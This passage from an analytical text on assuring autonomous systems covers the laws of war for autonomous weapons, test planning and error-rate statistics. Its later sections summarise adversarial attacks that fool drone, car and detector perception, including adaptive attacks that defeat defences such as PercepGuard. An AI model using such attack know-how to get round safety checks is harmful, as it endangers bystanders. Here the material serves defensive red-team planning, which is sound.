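- Distinction: attackers may aim only at combatants, at civilians who are directly taking part in the fighting, and at military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker has to assume that they are.
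- Proportionality: an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- Precautions: attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm to a minimum, give warning where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be wrong or the harm excessive.

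Developers can easily get proportionality wrong. Arkin, Wagner and colleagues summarise it in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems* as not using more force than the objective requires. A weapon built to that description could use the smallest bomb that will destroy a truck, even beside a full school, because the description leaves out the expected harm to civilians.

Distinction has hard cases, even though it sounds more like something engineers can test. A soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands is still wearing the uniform the classifier learned to recognise. Nobody may attack him once he has clearly surrendered, as long as he doesn't fight or try to escape, but a test set of correctly labelled uniforms would count him as a target. He might also surrender after the weapon has launched.

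A civilian loses protection only while directly taking part in the fighting. A farmer who lays a mine at dawn and is ploughing by noon looks the same all day, and he looks no different from a neighbour who only ploughs. In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller consider women cutting grass with metal sickles where the enemy has attacked before. To spare them, a soldier or a machine has to recognise that they are wearing ordinary clothes, cutting grass rather than digging trenches, and holding sickles rather than rifles.

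A system that correctly recognizes a civilian truck can still mistake a protected truck for a military objective, or the reverse, because pictures of the outside can't establish which it is. A truck full of building supplies for civilian use is protected, but the same truck full of ammunition is a military objective. After soldiers have unloaded the ammunition and the owner has driven the truck home, it is normally protected again.

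### Whether machines can make these judgements, or avoid them

The roboticist Noel Sharkey argues, as Trabucco and Heller report, that machines can't apply the rule of distinction. In his view, their sensors may be able to detect that something is human but not much else, the law doesn't define a civilian in a way that a programmer could code, and the common sense needed to fill the gap may not be computable. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to rule out autonomous weapons that target people, because protecting those who have surrendered or stopped taking part in the fighting depends on judgements about conduct, intent and cause in a specific attack.

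Sharkey's point about sensors is dated, since current AI models can describe a scene in far more detail than "human". His point about definitions is less dated, because the ploughing farmer is already easy to see and a sharper camera would not show what he did at dawn.

Trabucco and Heller reply that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier. Friendly fire accounted for 24% of American casualties in the 1991 Gulf War. People holding a gun are more likely to perceive a gun in someone else's hand. Trabucco and Heller also report that human misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in Afghanistan. That figure presumably covers only casualties caused by international forces, since the UN attributed most civilian casualties to insurgents. Machines feel no fear and can wait for a better look, even if waiting gets them destroyed.

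All this shows that soldiers make many mistakes, but not that machines would make fewer. Trabucco and Heller say nobody has done the systematic comparison. They propose listing the mental tasks behind each rule and measuring people and machines on each one. That would be useful for the truck and the sickles, where the experimenters know the answer. It would help less with proportionality, because the experimenters would first have to agree on how many civilian deaths destroying a bridge could justify.

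Other designers try to avoid the need to identify civilians. A weapon that attacks only tanks or radars doesn't have to classify people, and a weapon confined to an area without civilians has few chances to hurt one. Kwik (2026), in *Risks to IHL Compliance*, gives the example of a system that can't tell civilians from targets at all but operates in a desert. The law allows this, because an Article 36 review can restrict a weapon to certain circumstances. But Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, warns that a commander who reviews an AI weapon on the battlefield may not understand the test results or be able to reach anyone who does.

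This approach is more convincing, but it still requires some judgement. Arkin and colleagues describe a drone that may attack soldiers, small convoys and tanks within preset zones. It finds and correctly identifies a convoy in one of these zones, but the convoy is between a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The restrictions mostly settle the question of distinction but don't address proportionality. Allowing attacks on soldiers also brings back the problem of surrender.

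The restrictions therefore work best for objects that are military by nature, in places where no civilians will be present while the weapon is active. The assurance case then needs less evidence about the weapon's ability to tell targets from civilians and more about the place, such as who checked it, how recently, and what happens if refugees arrive. An enemy who knows the list of targets can also put civilians at risk by placing a listed object, such as a tank, beside a clinic.

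### What a reviewer should ask for

For the power station, or any system that has to tell people from targets or hazards, a reviewer could reasonably refuse to go further without the following:

- separate results for detection, classification, intent and permission to act, with an explanation of who decided the right answers and how often they disagreed;
- the miss rate and the false-alarm rate at the threshold used in service, and a curve showing both at other thresholds;
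- the expected number of real and false alarms a year in the traffic at this site, rather than on the test range;
- results for each group that the system could treat differently, such as children, wheelchair users and people in reflective clothing for a car, or helicopters and gliders for the power station, with the number of trials behind each figure;
- results by distance, light and weather in combination, with measured rainfall or visibility in place of labels such as "bad weather";
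- staged sequences in which the right answer changes, such as a person who vanishes under a car, a bus that is about to move off, or a drone that turns away;
- for a weapon, the legal rule behind each restriction, and the evidence that the restriction will hold;
- tests of what the system does with things it has never seen.

The last item requires the system to have an "unknown" label, so that it doesn't have to classify a party balloon as either a drone or a helicopter. Engineers can test this by leaving some kinds of object out of the training data and then showing them to the system. They should report how often the system labels these unfamiliar objects "unknown", how often it gives familiar objects the same label, and what it does after applying that label.

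They also have to account for "unknown" answers when they calculate the detection rate. Suppose that in 100 trial flights by hostile drones, the system answers "unknown" 40 times and correctly identifies 57 of the other 60. Leaving out the unknowns gives a detection rate of 95%, exactly what the main claim requires. Counting them as misses gives 57%, which is the right figure if the system ignores whatever it can't identify. If it passes unknowns to an operator, the detection rate depends on how well the operator identifies them. Even if the system answered "unknown" for only 2% of the 10,000 aircraft, the operator would have to check about 200 a year on top of the 69 alarms.

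## Planning the tests and working out how many are enough

Engineers start with cheap tests of the counter-drone system in many situations and finish with expensive tests in a few. Testing only over the town would be slow and dangerous, and if they tested only on a computer, nobody would know whether simulated haze affects the camera the way real haze does. At each stage they also have to decide how many trials are enough, and detecting rare errors often takes more trials than they can afford.

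### From simulation to field trials

The main American military guidance is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). Developmental testing takes place while engineers can still change the design, largely to find faults. Operational testing comes later, when ordinary users try to do the real job in realistic conditions. The department advises testers to begin with single components, such as a camera and its detection software, then test larger assemblies and finally the whole system.

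Testers can mix real and simulated parts. In military terms, a "live" trial has real people using real equipment, a "virtual" one has real people operating simulated equipment, and in a "constructive" one the people are simulated too. Figueiredo, Cook and Biggs, in *The Test and Evaluation of Intelligent Autonomous Systems (IAS)*, describe how QinetiQ, a company that runs British military test ranges, would use such mixtures for uncrewed aircraft. The new aircraft would first fly for real with simulated companions. Later it would fly at the same time as real ones but in separate airspace, and the testers would reduce the separation as they gained confidence. A similar sequence for the power station might be:

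| Stage | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated system, simulated aircraft | How the software behaves in millions of encounters, including ones too dangerous to stage | Whether real sensors would produce the same data |
| Real traffic data fed to the software in a laboratory | How often it mislabels the aircraft that actually fly there | Whether the installed system aims and fires correctly |
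| Installed system, simulated aircraft | Whether the hardware and the operator react in time | Whether the sensors, which this test bypasses, would detect the aircraft |
| Installed system, real drones, closed range | Whether everything works together | Whether it would also work over a town |
| Realistic exercise with the usual operators | Whether ordinary staff can use it | How often very rare errors happen |

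Tests can cover a great many situations only by simplifying them. If a field trial contradicts the simulation, the Department of Defense recommends finding and fixing the flaw in the simulation, then repeating the earlier runs. It also recommends saving field trials for conditions in which the result is uncertain, since a test that the system is sure to pass or fail provides little information. This is efficient, but it relies on the simulation to identify the uncertain conditions. If the simulation wrongly shows that gliders are easy to recognise, testers will not include one in the field trials. Some field trials should therefore cover conditions that looked easy in the simulation.

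### How a simulator earns credibility

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) contains the rules for simulations that replace live data in operational tests. Testers accredit a simulator for a specific use after checking it in the conditions where they will rely on it. A simulator that is good enough for training operators may be useless for counting false alarms.

The testers decide in advance how much error they can accept in the simulator's predictions. They then use the simulator to predict the results of live trials, carry out the trials and compare the results with the predictions. They must not check the simulator against the data they used to build it. If the engineers adjusted the simulated haze until it matched ten flights over the river, they need other flights to check whether it is accurate.

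The comparison should include the spread of the results as well as the average. The real camera might take between one and five seconds to confirm a target, while the simulated one always takes three. The averages may match, but the simulator will never produce the slow confirmation that leads to a shot over the market square.

Running a simulation more times reduces only the random part of its error. If the simulated haze is thinner than real haze, a million runs will give a precise but wrong estimate. Where there are no live data, testers can sometimes extrapolate from physical laws, and sometimes they have to refuse accreditation. Physics predicts quite well how a radar echo weakens with distance, but no comparable law predicts how a neural network will label a glider it has never seen.

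*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm for catching space debris. The arm had 20 requirements, such as choosing a good place to grip and avoiding collisions. Some requirements seemed satisfied in simulation but ran into hardware limits when researchers tested the arm on a physical rig.

Simulation can also be slow, because some autonomous software runs only in real time. At two minutes each, 300,000 simulated encounters would take one computer more than a year, or a hundred computers about four days.

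### Choosing scenarios and measuring coverage

The hazard analysis is a good place to start, since each unsafe action in it suggests at least one scenario. Recordings of real traffic add the variety of everyday conditions. Software can also search for the boundary at which a small change in conditions changes the system's output. Engineers should vary several conditions together, because the camera might work in haze and in low sun but fail when both occur at once.

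Testers can't try every combination of conditions. The Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could easily meet billions to trillions of them. Fifteen conditions with five settings each produce about 30 billion combinations, but fewer than a hundred well-chosen tests can include every pair of settings. Those tests would probably catch a failure that occurs only in haze and low sun, but might miss one that also requires a white helicopter.

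The engineers could truthfully report that these tests covered either 100% of pairs or less than four billionths of all possible combinations. The percentage also depends on how they divide up the conditions. Two tests cover visibility if the only settings are "good" and "bad", but it takes ten if visibility is divided into ten bands. Failing to think of a condition, such as a party balloon, doesn't lower the percentage.

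Code coverage, the share of a program's instructions that run during testing, is a poor guide to whether a neural network has been tested enough. A typical network performs the same calculations on every image, so a single photograph could run nearly all of its code.

For operational tests, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the conditions where the system will work. The power station's engineers could compare the test data for harmless aircraft with a year of recordings. They have little to compare with the test data for hostile aircraft, and adversaries will adapt anyway.

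### Keeping the tests independent

Under the same manual, the testers keep a set of data that shares no examples with the developers' data and that the developers never see. Otherwise, developers could tune the software to the test, perhaps without meaning to. The testers' set has to include both familiar and unfamiliar examples.

The manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, because the Department of Defense considered its procedures for testing them immature. A weapon that learned its tactics through reinforcement learning would still come under the general rules in the department's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), but testers would have less guidance.

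Independent testing also needs staff. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office cut from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The number had risen to 45 by September. The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 a year later, although some of those it dropped had finished testing or been cancelled. Its staff told congressional auditors that they lacked expertise in electronic warfare, such as jamming. The auditors warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented faults, but did not identify a case where this had happened.

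The Pentagon, which says the cuts save money, has also scrapped its public reports on weapons testing (Terrill, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). Outsiders will find it harder to tell whether a weapon's assurance case matches its test results.

### The rule of three

If the counter-drone system fired on everything it labelled hostile, it could afford to mislabel only about 1 in 100,000 harmless aircraft. Suppose its true error rate is p. The chance that it labels one harmless aircraft correctly is 1 − p, and the chance that it labels n of them correctly in a row is (1 − p)^n. The engineers want n to be so large that a system with error rate p would get through without a mistake only 5% of the time:

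(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, n ≈ 3/p, which is known as the rule of three. For an error rate of 1 in 100,000, the system has to classify about 300,000 harmless aircraft without error, which is 30 years of the power station's traffic.

If the engineers allow one error, they have to add the chance of exactly one error to the left-hand side, and n rises to about 474,000. The table also gives the number of trial flights by hostile drones needed to show a detection rate of at least 95%.

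| Errors allowed | Harmless aircraft needed | Years of traffic | Chance that a system ten times better than required passes | Hostile trial flights needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300,000 | 30 | 74% | 59 |
| One | 474,000 | 47 | 92% | 93 |
| Two | 630,000 | 63 | 97% | 124 |

If the test allows no errors, even a system ten times better than required fails it about one time in four. Allowing one error makes good systems less likely to fail but requires a longer test. The engineers have to choose how many errors to allow before testing starts. If they plan for 300,000 aircraft and extend the test to 474,000 only after seeing an error, the chance of passing a system that is right at the limit rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

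Fifty-nine flights cover only one set of conditions. Four types of drone, three kinds of weather and two directions of approach make 24 combinations, and testing each separately takes 1,416 flights.

These numbers depend on several assumptions:

- The trials are independent. If the same 200 aircraft make most of the flights, the second year of recordings mostly repeats the first, and 300,000 flights are worth far fewer.
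- The conditions are representative. Recordings from past years can't include next year's delivery drones, and ordinary traffic is no guide to what an adversary will send.
- The software stays the same. If the engineers try 20 versions that are all right at the limit, each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes by luck is 64%.
- The answers are right. If the people labelling the recordings make one mistake in a thousand, they will make 300 mistakes in 300,000 aircraft, while a system at the limit would make three.

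The problem remains with simulation, because the simulator itself has to be checked against live flights. Suppose engineers compare it with 100 live flights and the outcomes match every time. By the rule of three, the simulator could still predict the wrong outcome for 3% of flights. It may be useful for finding faults, but 100 matches can't justify relying on it to establish an error rate of 1 in 100,000.

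### What driverless miles can show

Kalra and Paddock (2016) made the same calculation for cars in the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*. The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. In 2016 this was a strong argument that test driving alone could not establish safety before driverless cars went on sale.

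Waymo has since covered almost that distance without human drivers. Its 2026 analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

For comparisons of this kind, Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA. It estimates the human rate from police records and mileage in the cities where it operates, and adjusts for where its cars drive. It also raises the human injury rate because many minor crashes are never reported to the police. This increase probably doesn't explain the result, though critics can reasonably question it. Even if it raised the human rate by half and was completely unjustified, the reduction would still be 73%.

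Chance doesn't explain the result either. If human drivers would have had, say, 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance, Waymo had about 180, and a count of that size varies by chance by only about 15% either way. The analysis is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people than average human drivers would have on the same streets.

One objection is that Waymo did the analysis itself. Another is that it compares Waymo's cars with average drivers, some of them in old cars without automatic brakes, so it doesn't show that a Waymo is as good as a careful driver in a new car, which is closer to the UN standard. The miles also come from many versions of the software, so the good record of earlier versions may not apply to later ones, such as the version that began passing stopped school buses in 2025.

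The evidence about deaths is much weaker, as critics such as Koopman have pointed out. At the rate RAND used, human drivers would cause or suffer about three deaths in 270 million miles. If a fleet had one, its true rate could plausibly be anything from almost zero to nearly twice the human rate. (The national rate also includes fast rural roads, where deaths are more common, so a fair comparison for city streets would probably need even more miles.)

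With so few deaths, the rule for which ones to count also affects the result. Waymo includes crashes regardless of who caused them, which avoids arguments about blame. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person died. On a strict reading, Waymo could no longer claim a fatality-free record, although its car was only waiting in traffic.

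The crash record is also weak evidence of how safe Waymo's cars would be under attack. Few people have seriously tried to make the cars hurt someone, and 270 million miles driven mostly among people who meant no harm can't show what would happen if more people tried.

### Ways to need fewer trials

Few owners can wait 30 years, so they have to combine trials with other evidence, such as results from another site. Suppose an identical system at an airport has already classified 200,000 harmless aircraft without error. If all of that experience applies to the power station, the engineers need only another 100,000 aircraft, or ten years of traffic. If they give it half weight because the airport has fewer gliders, they need another 200,000. The Department of Defense recommends Bayesian statistics, which combine earlier evidence with new results in this way. The weight is hard to choose, and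 a manufacturer has an incentive to choose a high one because it reduces the testing required.

Engineers can also use data from earlier versions of the same system, plotting errors against time to predict when the system will be good enough. But most models used for this assume that the environment stays the same, and the first fixes may have removed the easiest errors.

Engineers can also test rare and difficult events far more often than they occur. Suppose they have good reason to think that every dangerous mistake involves a medical helicopter, and that these helicopters are 1% of traffic. An overall error rate of 1 in 100,000 then corresponds to 1 in 1,000 for helicopters, so 3,000 error-free helicopter flights are enough, instead of 300,000 flights in ordinary traffic. The argument fails if the system also makes dangerous mistakes around gliders. If helicopters turn out to be 2% of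 traffic, the engineers need 6,000 helicopter flights.

The same method applies to the checks between a label and a shot, where the second sensor may wrongly confirm one false alarm in 25 and the operator may miss one wrong shot in 20. If no errors occur, about 75 trials are enough to show that the second sensor meets its limit, and about 60 are enough for the operator. But the operator's trials have to use aircraft that both sensors have already misidentified, because the operator might misread the same picture. Ordinary traffic supplies about two of these a year, so collecting 60 would again take 30 years. The engineers would have to stage them, and then justify the claim that the staged aircraft are as misleading as real ones.

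For some parts of a system, a mathematical proof can replace many tests. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a robot that patrols a nuclear store. Its controller slows the robot down when radiation passes one threshold and stops it at a higher one. A technique called model checking examines every sequence of events that a model of the controller allows, while testing covers only some of the possible sequences.

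At the power station, engineers might prove that the weapon stays locked after every report of fog, which would be stronger evidence than 1,000 bench tests of the lock. The proof would apply to a model of the software, so they would still have to show that the real software matches the model and that the sensor reports fog when it is present. Proofs also take a lot more work for large systems. To prove something about the classifier, they would first need an exact definition of what a glider looks like in a camera image, which nobody has.

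Engineers have less to show when a system is approved for narrower use. Tate (2019), in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, proposes that an authority license a system only within limits identified in testing, much as a car licence doesn't cover motorcycles. He also wants testers to measure why the system acts as it does, so that if a vehicle hits a tree, they can tell whether it failed to detect the tree, didn't recognise it, or chose to hit it to avoid something worse. He thinks a system that consistently acts for the right reasons deserves more trust in untested situations. That seems right, though the reasons are hard to extract from a large neural network.

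Suppose the power station's system may fire only along a stretch of river that 500 harmless aircraft use each year. The limit of one false engagement in ten years then allows an error rate of 1 in 5,000, and the engineers need 15,000 error-free trials instead of 300,000. Watching that stretch alone would still take 30 years, because showing that something happens less than once in ten years takes three times that long, however busy the site is. But the engineers could realistically collect 15,000 trials from recordings at other rivers, if the traffic there is similar enough. As on foggy days, the owner would need another defence wherever the system may not fire.

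## Testing against an opponent who adapts

Recordings of harmless traffic can show how often the counter-drone system makes mistakes when nobody is trying to cause them. To find out how often it would make mistakes under attack, the owner has to pay people to attack it and let them learn from their failures.

### Why a list of known attacks isn't enough

Suppose engineers test a system against 50 published tricks for fooling cameras and it withstands 49 of them. The 98% success rate reflects the choice of tricks more than the system's resistance to attack. An attacker who hears about the result will use the trick that worked, and an attacker who knows how the defence works may invent a new one.

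Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers encountered this problem years ago. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, by an attacker who knows how the defence works and is limited only by the threat model. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker can adapt again. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) treats a test against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence as only a sanity check.

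An attacker who adapts to a defence can make it much less effective. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes a printed pattern that makes a person seem farther away to a drone following them by camera, so that the drone comes closer. PercepGuard, a defence that checks whether an object moves like the thing it appears to be, detected 60.7% of these attacks on average. When the researchers redesigned the pattern with PercepGuard in mind, the detection rate fell to 2.8%, while the attack remained about as effective. These tests used recorded video. A company that had tested only the original pattern could have truthfully reported that its defence caught most attacks.

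Test results also go out of date. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes an attack on the lidar that some vehicles use to work out where they are. The attack caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane. Attacks of this kind often failed in places with many distinctive features, so a developer could have argued in a safety case that buildings protect a car in a city. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that succeeds much more often in such places, which is a serious defeater for that argument.

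### Average, worst case and cost

Suppose a team tries three tricks against the power station's system in the same 100 situations, and each trick makes a harmless aircraft look hostile in ten of them. The average success rate is 10%. But if no two tricks work in the same situation, an attacker who knows which one to use each time succeeds in 30. *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends taking the best attack for each situation before averaging, which gives this higher figure. An attacker who can also wait for one of those 30 situations may succeed nearly every time.

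The same test therefore gives a success rate of 10%, 30% or almost 100%, depending on what the attacker knows and how long they can wait. The organised group in the power station's threat model can wait for the right weather, so the 10% figure doesn't belong in the assurance case.

A success rate also doesn't measure the time and other resources an attack takes. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) measured the attacker's time by simulating the defence of a port against explosive boats disguised as pleasure craft. The defence raises an alarm if a boat that looks like a pleasure craft moves too fast or closes in on the port too fast. PercepGuard uses the same idea but measures movement with the camera that the attacker is trying to fool, whereas this defence would use radar.

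When disguised boats came straight in at 15 to 20 knots, the check on closing speed caught 94–95% of them. Boats that stayed below both limits mostly escaped detection, but they needed at least 31 minutes to cover the last six nautical miles. This delay helps the defenders only if they use it, for instance by sending a patrol boat to inspect slow arrivals. Attackers could also choose a route that left defenders about a minute between the alarm and the boats' arrival.

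The attacks were simulated, and the civilian boats' tracks were real but came from the boats' own position broadcasts instead of radar. Reifschneider doesn't offer the figures as predictions of performance at sea. The two checks together also flagged 4.9% of harmless approaches, and 12.3% of those by pleasure craft. At 4.9%, the power station would get about 490 false alarms a year, ten times as many as now. A check like this could prompt a closer look at a boat but couldn't justify firing on it.

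### Running a red-team exercise

A red-team exercise is a test like any other, so the owner and the reviewer should agree on the rules before it starts. The figures in this plan are invented, like the rest of the example.

| What to settle | A possible rule for the power station | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Make the system fire on a harmless aircraft, or make it hold fire while a hostile drone arrives | Engineers could prevent every wrong shot by making the system too cautious to fire |
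| Access | One team knows what is visible from the fence, one has the manuals and a copy of the software, and one person plays the maintenance contractor | These are the adversaries in the threat model |
| Budget | Six people for three months, with £200,000 for equipment | A team that fails after two days has shown very little |
| Rounds | At least three, with time for repairs in between; the informed team sees the repairs | Real attackers would also study the new version |
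| Independence | The reviewer chooses the team, and its fee doesn't depend on the result | A manufacturer might hire a gentle team |
| Bystanders | The weapon stays locked, the team uses its own aircraft on a closed range, and nobody interferes with signals outside it | A forged signal over the town could endanger a real helicopter |
| Stopping | Testing pauses if an outside aircraft approaches, and the exercise ends when the budget is spent | An owner who can stop at any time may stop after a good week |
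| Records | The team logs every attempt, the hours it took, and which safeguard stopped it | Three successes in four attempts are very different from three in 400 |

Comparing the two outside teams' results is a useful check on the exercise. The team with the software should do much better than the team at the fence. If it doesn't, it most likely made poor use of what it knew. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* calls such a result a red flag.

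The Department of Defense recommends repeating adversarial tests as testers learn more about the system, and using red teams again after it enters service. It also warns that testers' assumptions about an adversary may be wrong. For example, engineers may spend months on sophisticated attacks on the classifier and overlook a simple one, such as releasing party balloons.

Protecting bystanders usually makes a test less realistic. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) attacked the cameras of ordinary cars while driving them at 5 miles per hour on a rooftop car park with nobody else on it. At that speed, a sign stays in the cameras' view much longer than it would on a street. In some trials, Xie and colleagues carried a drone towards its target by hand instead of letting it fly. These were sensible precautions, but a red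 team's report should explain how such precautions could have changed the result.

### Attacks on whole cars and drones

An attack that fools one component may have no effect on the vehicle. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made a detector miss more than 70% of objects but didn't change how the complete system drove. Curran, Liu and colleagues write in *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (2024) that researchers rarely establish whether their attacks would make a car do anything dangerous.

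Wang and colleagues tested three published attacks that hide traffic signs from cameras. They used complete commercial products, four recent cars from best-selling brands. In the original papers, the attacks had worked on unfamiliar software 51.6% of the time on average. Outdoors, 28 of the 30 combinations of attack, sign and car failed in all three attempts. The other two succeeded in all three, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition.

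Attacks succeeded 6.67% of the time overall, but no individual car had that rate. Three of the four cars resisted every attack, and someone who wanted to cause harm would choose the fourth.

One reason for the failures may be that three of the cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had driven past it, even when the researchers hid the sign for a minute. Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign, and a single detection is enough. An attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each chance hides it all ten times only 35% of the time (0.9^10). But an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there has to succeed only once, so a 10% chance each time gives a 65% chance overall. If the counter-drone system kept every "hostile" label in this way, it would be harder to hide a hostile drone from it but easier to make a helicopter look like one.

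The experiment is good evidence that published attacks don't transfer reliably to commercial cars. It is weaker evidence that the cars would withstand a determined opponent, because the researchers couldn't inspect the cars' software and didn't revise the attacks after they failed. Three failures in a row are also compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%. And the researchers recorded whether the sign appeared on the car's display, not whether the car would have stopped.

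The deception worked much better on consumer drones. Xie and colleagues flew three models ten times each, without access to their software. The largest started 12 metres from the person it was following. It came within nine metres in six flights, close enough for someone to catch it with a net, and within six metres in three. The two smaller drones, which normally follow at about two metres, crashed in six and eight of their ten flights. Only one of the researchers' patterns worked on these products, though one is enough for an attack.

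The difference probably depends largely on whether another part of the system could correct the mistake. Many drones of this kind judge distance by how large the person looks in the picture, so they have no separate measurement to check the camera against. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested three driving programs in a simulator and found that some attacks fooled the vision model without steering the car off course, because the steering controller or a rule based on satellite positioning overrode the model. However, the simulated attacker knew only the vision model. An attacker who also knew the rules might have found a way around them.

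Wong and colleagues also found that attacks meant to stop the car often worked on more than one program, while attacks on the steering needed more tailoring. If this holds more generally, forcing a system into its fallback may be one of the easier attacks, which would be a problem for the power station.

### Forty attempts a year

Suppose adversaries try 40 times a year to make a harmless aircraft look hostile, and 30% of the attempts succeed. That adds 12 false alarms a year to the roughly 50 that happen by accident. The limit is one false engagement in ten years, or 0.1 a year. If the system fired after each of those 12 alarms, its rate of false engagements would be 120 times the limit.

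The second sensor and the operator are meant to prevent this, but at the error rates they are allowed, accidents alone use up the limit. How much attacks add to the total depends on how many of these safeguards the deception fools.

| What the deception fools | Share the second sensor confirms | Share the operator misses | Extra false engagements a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first sensor only | 1 in 25 | 1 in 20 | 0.024 |
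| Both sensors, half the time | 1 in 2 | 1 in 20 | 0.3 |
| Both sensors and the operator, each half the time | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 3 |

In the last row, attacks alone cause the system to fire on 30 harmless aircraft in ten years. Nobody could have predicted this from the ordinary test results, because the rates of one in 25 and one in 20 come from mistakes that nobody deliberately caused.

The engineers could try to make the classifier harder to fool. If the system fired on the label alone, they would have to reduce the attackers' success rate from 30% to 0.25%, and even that would be enough only if the attackers kept to 40 attempts. If failed attempts take little effort and nobody notices them, the attackers could make 400. The assurance case therefore has to rest on other safeguards as well.

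One safeguard is a second sensor that an attacker would have to fool in a different way. Nagata and colleagues detected false lidar readings by comparing them with readings from motion sensors inside the vehicle, which don't depend on outside light. But using a different kind of sensor isn't enough alone. *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025) reports deceiving a detector that listens for drones' radio signals, so that it missed one model of drone while still detecting most others. A daily check with a different model might have found nothing wrong. *TRIDENT* (2025), which presents a detector combining sound, video and radio, acknowledges that someone who knows how the detector weighs the three could cause false alarms. Requiring two sensors to agree separately makes this harder, because the attacker has to fool both.

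Firing restrictions also help, though less than the accident figures suggest. Allowing the system to fire only along a stretch of river used by 500 harmless aircraft a year removes about 95% of the accidental risk. It may remove hardly any of the risk from deliberate deception, because attackers can pick aircraft that fly there. A ban on firing at anything large enough to carry a person would be harder to get around, provided that the system measures size reliably. Attackers could then still trick the system into destroying a delivery drone, but not into killing a helicopter crew. The owner would need another defence against large hostile drones.

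The fallback limits how often a trick can work. If the system holds fire after one suspicious alarm until someone investigates, an attacker with a perfect trick can't use it 12 times. But the attacker may set off the alarm on purpose, then send a real drone while the weapon is locked. The red team should try this sequence.

### What a failed attack can support

One successful attack by the test team proves that a weakness exists, but failed attempts support only a much narrower claim, such as "six people with the manuals and a copy of version 4.1 spent three months trying to make the system fire on a harmless aircraft, and did not succeed." A reviewer can judge whether six people and three months are a fair match for the adversaries in the threat model.

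The owner can't turn that result into a failure rate. Forty failed attempts by one team aren't 40 independent trials, because the team may have overlooked the same thing every time. Similarly, if the team's quickest successful attack took six weeks, such a team needs at most six weeks to attack the system, and a more skilled attacker may need much less time.

Critics can fairly object that no amount of red teaming will find every possible attack. Curran and colleagues describe research on deceived sensors as a game of cat and mouse, in which a new attack gets around each new defence, and they note that defences are usually hard to prove secure.

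But engineers can limit what an attack achieves without knowing how it works. In Reifschneider's study, printed patterns sometimes hid a hostile boat from the camera, but in 420 attempts they never made it look like a harmless one. The main simulations still assumed that the camera had mistaken the boat for a harmless one, and measured what the remaining checks would do. The results therefore apply to any trick that produces the same mistake, including those nobody has invented yet. At the power station, testers could lock the weapon, feed the system a false "hostile" label for a helicopter, and count how often the remaining checks would have stopped the shot.

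This method doesn't cover an unknown attack that defeats several checks at once, for example through a software update that reaches all of them. The owner can reduce the number of these shared weak points and record the rest as residual doubts. Accepting the doubt may be reasonable if the worst result would be a destroyed delivery drone, but if the system could shoot down an airliner full of people, it probably shouldn't be able to fire by itself, however well the red-team exercise went.

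### Secrecy about weaknesses

Wang and colleagues reported the vulnerability to the car's manufacturer and agreed with the companies not to reveal which car it was. They published a list of five models, four of which they had tested. An owner of one of the five can't tell whether theirs is the one that can miss a stop sign, and outsiders can't check whether the manufacturer has fixed the vulnerability.

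Secrecy also hinders other researchers. None of the teams behind the three traffic-sign attacks had released their code, so Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the attacks by reading the papers and asking the teams. In a check against the original setup, one rebuilt attack succeeded 84.5% of the time, compared with the 60.5% reported in the original paper. Reifschneider released the test software and summaries of the results but withheld the trained detectors and the detailed patterns.

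For weapons, even official reviewers may not see all the data. The Department of Defense tells its testers to expect some companies to withhold important data from independent government evaluators as proprietary. A reviewer who can't see the failed defences, or the attacks that worked before the last repair, has to trust the manufacturer's summary.

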